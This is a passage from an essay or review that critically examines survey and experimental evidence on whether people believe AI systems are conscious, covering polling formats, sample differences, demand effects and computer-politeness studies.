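The same 100 answers can correctly produce four different headline figures. If a researcher counts everyone who answers above zero, 67 percent of people attribute some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. If the researcher counts only those who think consciousness is more likely than not, the figure is 17 percent. The median is 5 percent, because the 50th and 51st answers, ranked from lowest to highest, are both 5. The mean is about 20 percent if the 18 lowest answers above zero average 4 percent, the next 32 average 20 and the top 17 average 75.

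The same people could also produce the AIMS result. Suppose they now have to answer yes, no or not sure. The 17 at the top say yes and the 33 at zero say no. If 12 of the 18 people between 1 and 5 percent also say no, and everyone else says not sure, the totals are 17 yes, 45 no and 38 not sure. These match the percentages from the late 2024 AIMS wave.

The numbers in this invented example were chosen to fit, so it shows only that the headlines are compatible, not that the real surveys found the same opinions. Those surveys differed in their timing, their wording, the machines they covered and the panels they recruited from, and the difference in panels matters a good deal.

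*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples of Americans who answered the AIMS questions in November and December 2024. One was the usual AIMS sample, which the polling company Ipsos and others recruited to match the population. The other came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. In the Ipsos sample, 17 percent said that sentient AI already exists, 45 percent said no and 38 percent were not sure. On Prolific, 11 percent said yes, 64 percent said no and 25 percent were not sure. The share who said no was 19 points higher on Prolific, even though the wording and dates were the same.

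Dreksler and colleagues recruited their public sample on Prolific, as Colombatto and colleagues did for the 2024 study, so neither study's figures should be compared directly with the national AIMS results. Among Prolific participants, there is still a gap that the invented example cannot explain. In the summer of 2024, 57 percent placed ChatGPT above the bottom of the consciousness scale. A few months later, only 36 percent answered yes or not sure when asked whether any AI is sentient. Some people may think that ChatGPT is conscious but cannot feel pleasure or pain. It seems more likely that many people who would answer "no" if given that option will not move a slider all the way to the bottom of the scale.

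### How the form of a question changes the answer

On a scale from 1 to 100, only 1 means "no", and the other 99 positions count as "some possibility". A respondent who means "no" can therefore err only upwards, for example by stopping the slider at 4. Others avoid the ends of any scale because they don't like to call anything certain. Even the plate in the study by Ladak and colleagues did not average zero. In the 2024 data from Colombatto and colleagues, 43 percent of participants chose 1 and the median was 6, so roughly 7 percent must have chosen a number from 2 to 6. Counting answers up to 6 as "no" would turn the 57 percent majority for "some possibility" into an even split.

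Sliders also produce much higher averages than answers to a yes-or-no question would suggest. In the 2023 AIMS wave, respondents rated how far current AIs have the capacity for "having feelings", from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports an average of 36.5, although only 18.8 percent of respondents said that any AI is sentient. Even if all of those people had answered 100, the people who said "no" or "not sure" would still have had to average about 22 to produce that result. The researchers did not ask about an object such as a toaster for comparison, so it isn't possible to say how much of the 22 is due to the slider.

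The first AIMS wave showed a similar contrast. Respondents were divided among yes, no and not sure when asked whether AI could ever be sentient, but most thought sentient AI was likely within 100 years. When asked for a number of years, most of those who did not think it impossible expected it within 20. Pauketat and colleagues point out that answers to the question with categories suggested more uncertainty than answers to the questions that asked for a number.

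A likely reason is that a slider has no position for "I don't know". In AIMS, 38 or 39 percent of respondents chose "not sure", and they are the largest group whose answers a numerical scale will misrepresent. Researchers can also turn "no opinion" into a neutral opinion when they analyse the answers. On the first AIMS survey's agree-or-disagree questions, between 11 and 18 percent of respondents, depending on the group of questions, chose "no opinion" about AI, compared with 4 or 5 percent for questions about animals and the environment. When Pauketat and colleagues combined the questions into overall scores, they counted "no opinion" as the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing. They did this because leaving those people out might have biased the results, but it meant that people who had reported no opinion were recorded as neutral.

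People who have no opinion often give one anyway. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act", a law that did not exist. About a third offered an opinion, and far fewer did so when the question explicitly allowed them to have none. Unlike the Act, the question of whether software has experiences is real, but many respondents will not have thought about it before being asked. Dreksler and colleagues warn that their respondents' answers may be unstable for this reason. Members of the public in their survey rated their confidence in their own forecasts at a median of 52 out of 100.

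The survey by Dreksler and colleagues also allows a rough check on whether people reason from what they say. It asked which tasks an AI could perform as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience. Thirty-one percent of the public said this was true of holding a convincing conversation online, and 68 percent said it was true of working as a therapist. ChatGPT had been publicly available for a year and a half by then. Someone who thinks that convincing conversation requires experience, and finds ChatGPT convincing, should consider it quite likely that ChatGPT has experience. Yet three-quarters of the public put the probability for any current AI at 25 percent or less. Perhaps the 31 percent were not impressed by ChatGPT's conversation. But they may also have answered the two questions without connecting them, which is not how people treat something they genuinely believe.

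Yes-saying mainly affects questions that ask respondents to agree or disagree with a statement. In the 1970s, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent did. They asked a comparable group whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57 percent did. The percentages add up to 117, so at least one person in six would apparently have agreed with both statements.

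The AIMS question about sentience is less exposed, because respondents can say "not sure". But many of the other AIMS questions are agree-or-disagree statements, and Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that yes-saying and social desirability could have raised support for statements such as "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", with which 75 percent agreed in 2021. They take some reassurance from the fact that respondents also agreed with unfriendly statements, including that AIs should be subservient to humans. This addresses the worry about social desirability well but the worry about yes-saying poorly, since a yes-sayer would agree with both kinds of statement. Yes-saying could also explain why the Ipsos sample scored higher than the Prolific sample not only on moral concern for AI and support for activism on its behalf, but also on caution and on seeing AI as a threat,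 although Pauketat and colleagues did not test that explanation. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI accounted for very little of the gap in moral concern between the two samples.

Careless answers distort some results more than others. Suppose ten people in a sample of 100 move a slider at random. Nearly all ten will land above 1, so they can add almost ten points to the share who attribute "some possibility" of consciousness. They will add about five points to the mean if the others average close to zero, and will usually move the median much less. If the same ten people choose at random from yes, no and not sure, only three or four will say yes. Dreksler and colleagues removed just 12 of their 838 public respondents for failing an attention check, but a single check catches only people who were careless at that moment. They also discarded forecasts that gave such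 a system a lower probability of existing by a later date than by an earlier one, which is contradictory.

Finally, respondents may not understand the words, or may understand them differently from the researchers. Live Science reports Colombatto and Fleming's view that non-experts do not understand phenomenal consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. Definitions help, but they also change the question. The definition Dreksler and colleagues used is broad enough that a person could answer yes because an AI with a camera can see. The AIMS definition covers only good and bad experiences, and Dreksler and colleagues caution that emphasising pleasure and pain may make people more sceptical. The AIMS question therefore covers any AI anywhere but defines narrowly what that AI would need to have. The first would tend to increase yes answers and the second to reduce them, and nobody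 has measured which effect is stronger.

### Ratings that predict other ratings

Colombatto and Fleming argued that their respondents were not just moving a slider without meaning much by it, because the ratings predicted other attributions. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to credit it with the mental states that people associate with having experiences. Colombatto and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. Consciousness ratings correlated strongly with ratings for states such as happiness and fear, and more weakly with ratings for abilities such as planning and reasoning.

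Much of this agreement could arise because the same person rated the same chatbot on the same kind of slider within a few minutes. Someone who habitually avoids the ends of scales will do so on every question. A polite respondent will give polite answers about both consciousness and happiness, and a respondent who is playing along will want their answers to be consistent.

Shared method less easily explains why consciousness ratings were more closely related to ratings of happiness than of planning, since a person who just pushes every slider to the right would raise both equally. The difference suggests that participants took "conscious experiences" to mean something closer to feeling than to intelligence. Because the word "conscious" can be ambiguous, this is useful evidence that they understood the question. It is much weaker evidence that they believed their answers, because someone who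 is imagining or pretending understands the question just as well.

A better test compares the ratings with behavior. In the 2024 study, participants took a quiz about the populations of countries and could change their answers after seeing advice said to come from ChatGPT. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said that they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of .25 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But they were no more likely to take the advice. That correlation was −.10, and the statistical analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. The quiz was sensitive enough to detect some relationships, because people who said they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general did take it more often, with a correlation of .41.

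Shared method would produce this pattern, in which one self-report predicts another but does not predict what people did. However, the result is not decisive evidence against belief, because a person who is sure that ChatGPT has feelings has no particular reason to think it knows whether Colombia has more inhabitants than Germany. Taking advice makes sense if one thinks the adviser is well informed, and participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent did take more of its advice. To find out whether consciousness ratings express belief, researchers would need to compare them with behaviour that depends on whether people think the chatbot has feelings.

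### More use, but no more belief

Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Colombatto interpreted this causally, telling the University of Waterloo that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that something very different from us has a mind. If that is right, the public should have become more inclined to see minds in AI as chatbots spread.

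The AIMS surveys show no such increase. The share of Americans who think that some current AI is sentient was 18 percent in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, 19 percent in 2023, and 17 percent in both 2024 and November 2026. Sentience Institute reports that ratings of AI's emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 but had fallen back to their 2021 level by 2026, even though AI use grew rapidly. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports that even the rise to 2023 was strongest for the capacity to think analytically, and that only nine of 93 comparisons showed significant changes.

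Other comparisons count against the idea that using AI makes people believe in its feelings. On Prolific, 64 percent of participants had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29 percent in the Ipsos sample, but the Prolific participants were less likely to think that sentient AI exists. In the first AIMS wave, owning an AI or robotic device did not predict how much mind or moral importance people attributed to AI, although reading and watching more about AI, including fiction, predicted most of these measures. The correlation that Colombatto and Fleming found could therefore arise because people who already feel that ChatGPT is someone to talk to talk to it more.

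Their own scale showed a fall instead, with the share of people who chose 1, the lowest rating, growing from 33 percent in 2023 to 43 percent 13 months later. Only the second study included the quiz, but it can't easily explain the change, because participants who took it first gave, if anything, slightly higher ratings. The exclusions might explain more of it, because careless participants seldom choose exactly 1. Colombatto and colleagues dropped 82 people because of the catch questions. If those people had stayed in the sample and none had chosen 1, the share choosing 1 would have been about 36 percent. Unless the first survey removed similar people by other means, part of the apparent growth in scepticism could come from better data.

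The flat AIMS trend does not rule out a small effect of AI use. If regular users were ten points more likely than other people to say that some AI is sentient, and the share of regular users grew by 30 points, the national figure would rise by only three points, about the survey's margin of error. An opposite effect could also hide the effect of use. Americans grew more worried about AI over the same period, and Janet Pauketat, who led the surveys for the Sentience Institute, thinks that people are reacting against the moral inclusion of sentient AIs. Some people who feel threatened by AI may rate its capacity for feeling lower than they otherwise would. And because each wave questioned new people, the surveys could not show whether some Americans had come to believe in AI sentience while about as many others had stopped.

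The 2021 figure is nevertheless evidence against reading the 17 percent as a count of people whom chatbots have convinced. Nearly the same share said yes when the AI most people knew was a voice assistant used for simple tasks such as setting timers. If respondents were judging the AI they used, their answers should have changed as it did. The steady figure fits better with a mixture of guesses, yes-saying, loose use of the word "sentient" and convictions that have little to do with any particular product, such as the view that artificial beings contain a spirit.

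### Whether people hide the belief

Most of these problems would make belief in AI minds look more common than it is, but some respondents could be hiding their belief out of embarrassment. If so, the opinions of the people around them should affect their answers.

The AIMS survey asked respondents how far they agreed that "Most people who are important to me think that robots/AIs cannot have feelings". Pauketat and colleagues found that people who agreed expressed more moral concern for AIs, and also more caution about developing sentient ones. If respondents were adapting their answers to their friends' opinions, those with sceptical friends should have expressed less concern. The researchers could not explain the result and declined to interpret it, partly because a single question is an unreliable measure. One possible explanation is that people who sympathise with AI are more likely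 to have raised the subject and discovered that their friends disagree, whereas people who never think about robots don't know what their friends believe. A tendency to agree with any statement might also contribute, at least to the link with caution, because respondents reported both their friends' scepticism and their own caution by agreeing with statements.

Dreksler and colleagues provide a second clue. They asked the public how likely it was that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median answer was 30 percent. Respondents typically guessed that the public's median would be 40 percent and that AI researchers' would be 50, though the researchers' actual median was 25. People who feared ridicule for taking the idea seriously are unlikely to have guessed that others took it more seriously than they did. Respondents who wanted to fit in with what they thought others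 believed would have raised their own answers. But these guesses are about the future, and it is probably more respectable to say that machines may feel in ten years than to say that a chatbot feels today.

Neither result directly measures whether respondents conceal their beliefs. The AIMS question is about what a respondent's friends think, not whether the respondent would mind disagreeing with them. Answering online without an interviewer probably removes some of the embarrassment, but people can still be reluctant to admit a belief. Researchers would learn more from a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell whether they agreed with the one about AI feelings.

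## Experiments that change how an AI is described or behaves

A survey can show that some people attribute more feeling to AI than others do, but not what would change their answers. To test that, researchers change one thing about an AI, such as its description or how it speaks, and randomly assign participants to the different versions. Random assignment should spread careless people and those who avoid the ends of a slider about evenly across the groups, so their habits largely cancel out when researchers compare averages. Politeness, pity and guesses about the hypothesis still affect the comparison if one version gives participants more reason for them.

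### Told that it feels, then asked whether it feels

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. In the experiment on sentience, 256 people read one of two lists of facts. In one list, Corion had no senses, moods or emotions. In the other, it had "unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods, and felt "intense pleasure" when a cool breeze entered the room. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and rated Corion from 0 to 100 on capacities such as feeling pain. Ratings averaged 6 among people who had read that Corion was not sentient and 69 among those who had read that it was.

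That is a difference of about 2.9 standard deviations, compared with a few tenths in a typical psychology experiment. It provides almost no evidence about belief, because Corion does not exist and participants knew only what the researchers had told them about it.

Pauketat and colleagues present the rating of 69 as a manipulation check, a question that shows whether participants took in what the researchers had changed, and not as a discovery about belief. They needed this check because the other comparisons would have meant little if both groups had rated Corion alike. A finding about belief would be a change in what participants think about AI systems that exist, or at least about something the text had left open.

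By that standard, the experiment's measure of "mind perception" is nearly a second manipulation check. It rose by about 45 points, but it covered capacities such as "having feelings", which participants had just read that the AI had or lacked, and its correlation with the sentience ratings was .89. A control target would show how much the text alone can raise the ratings. If people read that a toaster enjoyed the breeze and the toaster also scored 69, few would take this as evidence that the public believes toasters are sentient. The AI's score of 69 does suggest that not everyone simply repeated the premise, since the average would then have been near 100. Perhaps some participants doubted, even within the story, that a machine could feel pain.

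The experiment on autonomy comes closer to showing that people draw their own conclusions. Its 254 participants read that Corion either could or could not switch itself on, set its own goals and act independently. Although the lists were about independence, people who read about the autonomous Corion rated its sentience about 30 points higher. Part of this difference probably came from the story. The autonomous Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, which implies that it sensed the breeze, and one of the sentience questions was about perceiving with the senses.

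Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, told every participant both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. Autonomy then accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in sentience ratings. It seems that people in the earlier experiment had inferred what the story left out, and that people inferred much less when the researchers supplied that information.

Participants also responded to statements about AI in general, such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", which they could not answer by remembering the facts about Corion. The effects on these responses were far smaller. In the first sentience experiment, reading about a sentient Corion raised agreement that fairness applies to AI by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. In the largest experiment, whether Corion was described as sentient accounted for about 62 percent of the variation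 in ratings of its sentience but 2 percent of the variation in views on how people should treat AI. Support for banning some kinds of advanced AI rose in one experiment, fell in the next and stayed the same in the last.

The small shift in moral attitudes appeared in several experiments and is probably real. But people who have just read about an unfairly treated assistant may simply feel more generous towards machines when they answer the next questions. Pauketat and colleagues did not analyse any question about whether existing AI systems feel anything, so the experiments don't show whether the story changed anyone's mind about that.

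### Videos about real language models

Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, tested whether short videos change how people see large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. In November 2024 they recruited 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI. One group of 118 watched no video. The others watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines that predict the next word (116 people), as tools for jobs such as summarising text (119), or as companions (117). The videos had the same narrator and similar graphics, introductions and endings, but the companion video compared talking to a language model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, including reasoning, feeling love and getting hungry,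 from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

The companion group's average rating was 3.37, compared with 2.89 for people who saw no video, 2.90 for the tool group and 2.80 for the machine group. To find out whether viewers were only repeating the film, Chen and colleagues separated the five capacities it mentioned, such as "having a personality", from the other 35. Compared with no video, the companion film raised ratings of the five from 4.13 to 5.12 and ratings of the rest from 2.66 to 3.05. Repetition therefore explains some of the effect, but apparently not all.

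However, the division somewhat understates how much the film suggested to viewers. "Feeling love" was not among the five, but a viewer who has just heard about a friend who truly cares needs to infer little to rate it higher. An increase for "telling right from wrong" is better evidence that viewers drew their own conclusions, because it is further from anything in the film.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, grouping capacities whose ratings rose and fell together. The companion film raised ratings of emotional capacities from 1.62 in the other groups to 2.15, and of cognitive capacities from 4.47 to 5.00. Ratings of physiological capacities, such as hunger, hardly differed (1.12 and 1.14). The original analysis had reported an increase for "body" capacities, but that category, taken from older research, also included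 joy, free will and consciousness.

The hunger ratings work as a control within the questionnaire. If the film had only put people in the mood to choose higher numbers, hunger ratings should have risen as well. However, they cannot rule out demand effects, because a participant who wanted to help the researchers would probably not have thought they were hoping for higher hunger ratings. Even after a film about caring companions, the average viewer rated language models' emotional capacities close to "not at all capable".

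Chen and colleagues also asked viewers to report one thing they had learned from the video. This was meant to keep them attentive, but it made the procedure resemble a lesson followed by a test, so viewers may have given the answers they had been taught. The results for the machine video are evidence against this simple explanation. That video presented language models as merely predicting words, yet its viewers rated cognitive capacities no lower than people who had watched no video did, although the ratings had plenty of room to fall. Perhaps most viewers already thought of language models as machines, so the video gave them no reason to change their ratings.

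Chen and colleagues repeated the study with 604 people in August 2025, and the companion film again raised ratings of mental capacities. This time participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Those who had seen the machine film were less likely to rely on responses that contradicted themselves. So a short film can affect what people do as well as what they say. But noticing a contradiction depends on how reliable someone thinks a system is, and has no obvious connection with whether they think it has feelings.

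### How large demand effects are

Anyone who has just watched a film about a caring companion can guess which ratings would suit the researchers. Orne proposed measuring how much such clues reveal by describing the experiment to people who do not take part in it and asking them to answer as they think a participant would. If their answers match those of real participants, the clues alone could have produced the result. The Corion result would probably do badly on this test, since almost anyone could predict that people who read about Corion's intense pleasure would rate it as more sentient. The film result might do better, because an outsider would probably expect the machine film to lower ratings, and it didn't.

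Participants who guess a study's hypothesis may still not go along with it. In 1970 the psychologists Harold Sigall, Elliot Aronson and Thomas Van Hoose had people copy out telephone numbers. When participants heard that fast work was a sign of an obsessive personality, they slowed down, even though the researchers had said they expected an increase. They cared more about looking good than about being helpful. The wish to look good could also keep ratings of a chatbot low, even when participants know that the researchers would like high ones.

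Estimates of how much demand effects matter vary considerably. The political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) repeated five survey experiments online with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the experiments' results. Even paying participants extra to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently shift their responses.

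In a 2018 study by De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, some participants were told only that the researchers expected a high response, and others that they expected a low one. The two groups' responses differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. The gap grew to about 0.6 when participants were told they would be doing the researchers a favour by responding that way. A later meta-analysis by Nicholas Coles and colleagues found an average between these two figures, at 0.2 standard deviations.

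These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers applied different amounts of pressure to different kinds of question. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants presumably had settled political opinions, which a hint about the hypothesis gave them little reason to change. Opinions about AI feelings are probably less settled, and Dreksler and colleagues warned that their respondents' answers might be unstable. Mummolo and Peterson's result is therefore reassuring about online surveys in general, but only mildly so about surveys on AI feelings.

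Judging by the precision of the reported averages, the companion film raised overall ratings by roughly 0.6 standard deviations compared with no video. By these estimates, an average demand effect would explain about a third of that difference, and a strong one could explain all of it. Chen and colleagues did not vary what participants thought the researchers expected, so their data cannot show how much of the difference was a demand effect.

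Demand is a less likely explanation for Corion's difference of 2.9 standard deviations, which is far beyond the usual range. But people may repeat a premise without trying to please anyone. They may think the question is about a character in a story and answer it accurately, and removing all demand would not change that.

### Putting limits on demand

De Quidt and colleagues' method of paired hints can also show how much of an experimental effect might come from demand. Suppose researchers want to know whether people credit a chatbot with more feeling when it mentions being lonely. A treated group reads a conversation in which the chatbot mentions loneliness, and a control group reads the same conversation without those lines. Within each group, half the participants also read that the researchers expect high ratings, and half that they expect low ones. The average ratings below are invented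 for this example.

| | Cue to rate high | Cue to rate low |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group (chatbot mentions loneliness) | 58 | 50 |
| Control group (it does not) | 42 | 36 |

If nobody had felt any pressure, the treated group's average would presumably have been between 50 and 58, and the control group's between 36 and 42. The effect of mentioning loneliness is therefore between 8 points (50 − 42) and 22 points (58 − 36). If the lower limit had been below zero, the researchers could not have ruled out that demand produced the whole effect.

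The wider range allows for the possibility that, without the cues, demand differs between the two groups. Participants whose chatbot talks about its loneliness get a hint that the researchers want a high rating, while those with a businesslike chatbot get no such hint or the opposite one. Comparing only groups that received the same cue gives 58 − 42 = 16 and 50 − 36 = 14, which looks much more precise but holds demand equal.

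The method assumes that in each group the average without any demand lies between the two cued averages. This requires each cue to push ratings in the direction it names, and to be at least as strong as any existing pressure the other way. If the loneliness lines alone added 15 points of demand and the cue to rate low removed only 5, the treated group's 50 would still be 10 points above its average without demand, and the lower limit of 8 would be too high. The assumption also fails if participants react against an obvious hint, as Orne thought many would, because a cue to rate high then lowers their ratings.

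Participants may instead treat the cue as information and change their opinion, for example because they suppose that researchers who expect high ratings must know something. This does less harm, because it only makes the range wider than it needs to be. Even a secure lower limit of 8 points could not be read as 8 points of belief. The limit accounts only for responses to the researchers' expectations, so some of the 8 points could still come from pity for a lonely chatbot or from answers about the character it seems to be playing.

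### What in a chatbot's own words makes a difference

*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) examined which features of a chatbot's text make it seem conscious. The study used 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic. Three researchers scored each passage on eight features, including knowledge, fluency and empathy. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated from 1 to 5 how conscious each passage made the AI seem.

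Kang and colleagues analysed each person's 99 ratings separately to see which features predicted them. The features significantly predicted the ratings of 82 of the 123 people. The chatbot's reflection on its own inner states significantly influenced the ratings of 39 of the 82, and its expression of its own emotions influenced those of 35. Both mostly raised the ratings. Knowledge also influenced the ratings of 39 people, but mostly lowered them. Empathy with the user made little difference, so a chatbot that says it is sad seems more conscious to these readers than one that notices the user's sadness.

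The same feature could have opposite effects on different people. When Kang and colleagues sorted the 82 respondents into seven groups with similar patterns, fluent language lowered ratings in one group and raised them in another. Perhaps some readers take fluency as a sign of a person, while others take it as a sign of a well-trained machine. An experiment that reports only averages can miss this. If fluency raises ratings by half a point for half the participants and lowers them by half a point for the rest, the average effect is zero, and a researcher may conclude that fluency does not matter.

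The disagreement also makes demand effects a less likely explanation. If all the readers had guessed that fluent passages were supposed to seem conscious and had tried to help, their ratings should have moved in the same direction. They reacted in opposite ways, which fits better with people applying their own ideas about what a conscious being sounds like. This type of analysis will divide almost any data into groups, so the result calls for some caution. Kang and Kim later left out each of the 82 respondents in turn and could still assign 79 of them to their original group. The groups are stable within this sample, but researchers would need new respondents to find out whether the same seven exist elsewhere.

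A more serious problem is that Kang and colleagues scored the passages' features but did not change them. Passages in which Claude reflects on itself probably also differ from the others in topic, length and the question that prompted them. The researchers could have tested the effect of self-reflection more directly by adding or deleting a few reflective sentences and keeping the rest of each passage the same.

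A milder form of the difficulty with Corion also arises here. Kang and colleagues defined self-reflection partly as recognising oneself as a distinct entity and reflecting on internal states, so a passage that does this well comes close to a claim that its author is conscious. Readers who give it a 5 may mean only that the text portrays a conscious speaker very convincingly, as a critic might say of a good monologue.

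At the end of the survey, respondents rated how likely it was that Claude was conscious. Only 9 percent chose the lowest of the five ratings, and 46 percent chose one of the top two. This is far more belief than the American surveys found, and Kang and colleagues took it to mean that a majority believe AI consciousness is possible. But respondents had just answered 99 questions that had them look for signs of consciousness in a chatbot's most expressive output. Without a group that answered the final question first, there is no way to know how many of the 46 percent would have given the same rating before the survey.

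### Online effects that did not appear with a real robot

*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020) first reports two online experiments in which people saw NAO, a small humanoid robot, but did not interact with it. People rated NAO's mental capacities higher when it was described as having a richer mind or behaved more sociably. In one experiment, 77 people saw its picture with a description that suggested either a rich or a limited mind. On a five-point scale, they gave it average ratings of 2.79 and 2.14 respectively. In the other, 62 people watched videos of NAO playing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between poles. A sociable NAO waved, looked at its partner and said that it really enjoyed the game. An unsociable one looked only at the puzzle and announced that its partner was the 27th person to play. The sociable version received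 an average rating of 2.39 and the unsociable one 1.79. Both differences were large, at about 0.8 standard deviations.

Wallkötter and colleagues then had 99 students at Uppsala University play the game with the robot itself. Each student read one of the two descriptions and met one of the two versions of NAO. This time the richer description raised ratings only from 2.31 to 2.50, and sociable behaviour raised them by the same amount. Neither effect was statistically significant.

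The researchers suggest that a single description or habit matters less in a real encounter because people form so many other impressions of the robot. The ratings of its behaviour fit this idea. The unsociable NAO scored 0.5 points higher in person than on video, while the sociable one scored only 0.1 higher. Most of the difference between the two disappeared in person because the unsociable robot seemed to have more of a mind when people met it.

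The description may have lost its effect for a simpler reason. Online, the text and the questionnaire were on the same page, so participants could almost copy their answers from the text. Participants in Uppsala read the description, played a whole game and only then rated the robot. If the online effect came largely from repeating the text, it should shrink when the text is no longer visible. This would not explain why behaviour also made less difference, since the people who watched the videos had no description to copy.

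The evidence that online and real encounters differ is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A significant effect online and a non-significant one in the laboratory do not by themselves show that the two effects are different. When Wallkötter and colleagues compared them directly, the difference was not significant for either the description (p = .069) or the behaviour (p = .107), and they recommend repeating the comparison with more than 200 people. The groups also differed in other ways. The online participants were paid workers who watched for about five minutes, and 170 of the 232 who completed the video study had failed an attention check. The laboratory participants were students who spent about 25 minutes on the experiment and played the game themselves. The results are a good reason not to assume that the effect of a written description will persist when people meet the machine,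 but they do not prove that it won't.

### First answers and second thoughts

The students in Uppsala had longer to think about the robot than the people online, and researchers disagree about how more thought affects such answers. In a view developed by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, people automatically see human qualities in machines and correct themselves only if they have the knowledge and motivation. In the opposite view, which Daniel Levin and colleagues call selective attribution, adults at first distinguish sharply between machines and living things, and become more willing to credit a machine with a mind as they think about it.

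*The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments in support of selective attribution. In the first, people who answered quickly distinguished more sharply between humans and machines than people who answered slowly. In the second, participants predicted whether a robot would keep choosing the same object after somebody had moved it, as a person with a goal would. They credited the robot with more of a goal only after closely watching it make a series of choices.

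Baker and colleagues ran two online experiments in 2016, with 122 and 115 participants, to test whether mental conflict makes people attribute more mind to a robot. To try to create conflict, they had participants write arguments for or against believing in God in the first experiment, and for or against calling baseball America's national sport in the second. Participants then watched a 34-second film in which a woman looking for her keys finds a small robot holding them, and rated the robot's mind. In both experiments, people who reported more conflict, for example by agreeing that they would like to change some of their answers, gave the robot higher ratings.

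This is weak evidence that people revise their answers upwards, because Baker and colleagues did not compare anyone's first answer with a later one. Perhaps people rated the robot highly first and then felt uneasy about it. The second experiment partly addresses this objection, because conflict that participants reported before they saw the robot also predicted their ratings.

Yes-saying is another possible explanation, since it would raise scores for both conflict and mind. Consistent with this, the questions on which agreement meant *less* conflict were the poorest predictors. However, general feelings of conflict over the previous days and weeks did not predict the ratings, and yes-saying should have affected those answers too. In the writing task, arguing against a belief went with lower ratings of the robot's mind in the first experiment but higher ratings in the second.

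Thinking more about a machine probably doesn't always make people attribute more intention to it, or always less. In an earlier study by Levin and colleagues, people worked with a robot that could not perceive the simulated victims of an accident, and those who felt more conflict attributed less intention to computers. They had discovered the robot's limits, while participants who look closely at a robot making sensible choices find evidence of ability. If thinking makes people responsive to whatever evidence they have, Epley and Levin can both be right about different situations.

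Which of a person's answers shows what they really believe also varies. If a man says that a chatbot is upset, then laughs and says that of course it isn't, his second answer is the better guide, provided that he goes on to act on it. But suppose a woman says at once that chatbots feel nothing, reads 99 expressive passages and then says that perhaps they do. She may have believed her first answer until the passages changed her mind, or she may have given it only because she thought it was what sensible people say. Her second answer may reflect a new belief or a passing impression created by the study. Asking her again a few weeks later, in a questionnaire with no obvious link to the passages, would help researchers tell which, but it could not show what she believed before reading them.

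## Experiments on politeness to machines

Politeness is one of the few confounds that researchers have tried to isolate directly, by changing who asks the questions. People tend to judge a person more kindly when that person asks for the judgment than when a third party does. Reeves and Nass (1996) use their own book as an example. A reader they telephoned would probably say it was fine, but might be less positive if someone else called. If people are polite to computers too, they should rate a computer more highly when it asks about its own performance than when something else asks.

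### A computer asks about itself

Clifford Nass and colleagues reported such an effect in 1994, and Nass, Moon and Carney published the standard account in 1999. The procedure is well documented because Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it from the original scripts. Each participant worked alone at a desktop computer, which presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then gave a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. The facts were supposedly chosen to suit what the participant already knew, but everyone got the same facts and questions, and the questions had no correct answers. The computer then told every participant that 8 of their answers were right and praised its own teaching, with remarks such as "this computer performed extremely well". Finally, participants rated the sessions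 on 21 items, using adjectives such as competent, friendly and warm.

In the original study, a third of the participants gave these ratings on the computer they had just used, a third on another computer and a third on paper. The procedure was otherwise identical, so apart from chance, only the source of the questions could make the ratings differ. The computer had praised its own performance, so the polite answer was clearly to agree. Nass and colleagues chose experienced users, who were unlikely to think that a computer deserved courtesy. They ran the experiment once with a computer that spoke and once with one that displayed only text and called itself "this computer", never "I".

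Both times, participants gave the highest ratings when they evaluated the computer on that same computer. The differences ranged from 1.07 to 2.06 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. In the 1994 data, the average rating was 5.6 when participants answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. Answers given on the same computer also varied less from person to person, which Nass and colleagues took as a sign of white lies.

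However, each group contained only ten people. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The typical effect in social psychology is a little over 0.4 standard deviations, and an experiment of this size would miss it about 85 percent of the time. If the experiment did detect an effect that small, chance must have made it look bigger than it is. The reported difference of 1.07 is compatible with a true effect anywhere between roughly 0.1 and 2.

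### Robots, phones and websites

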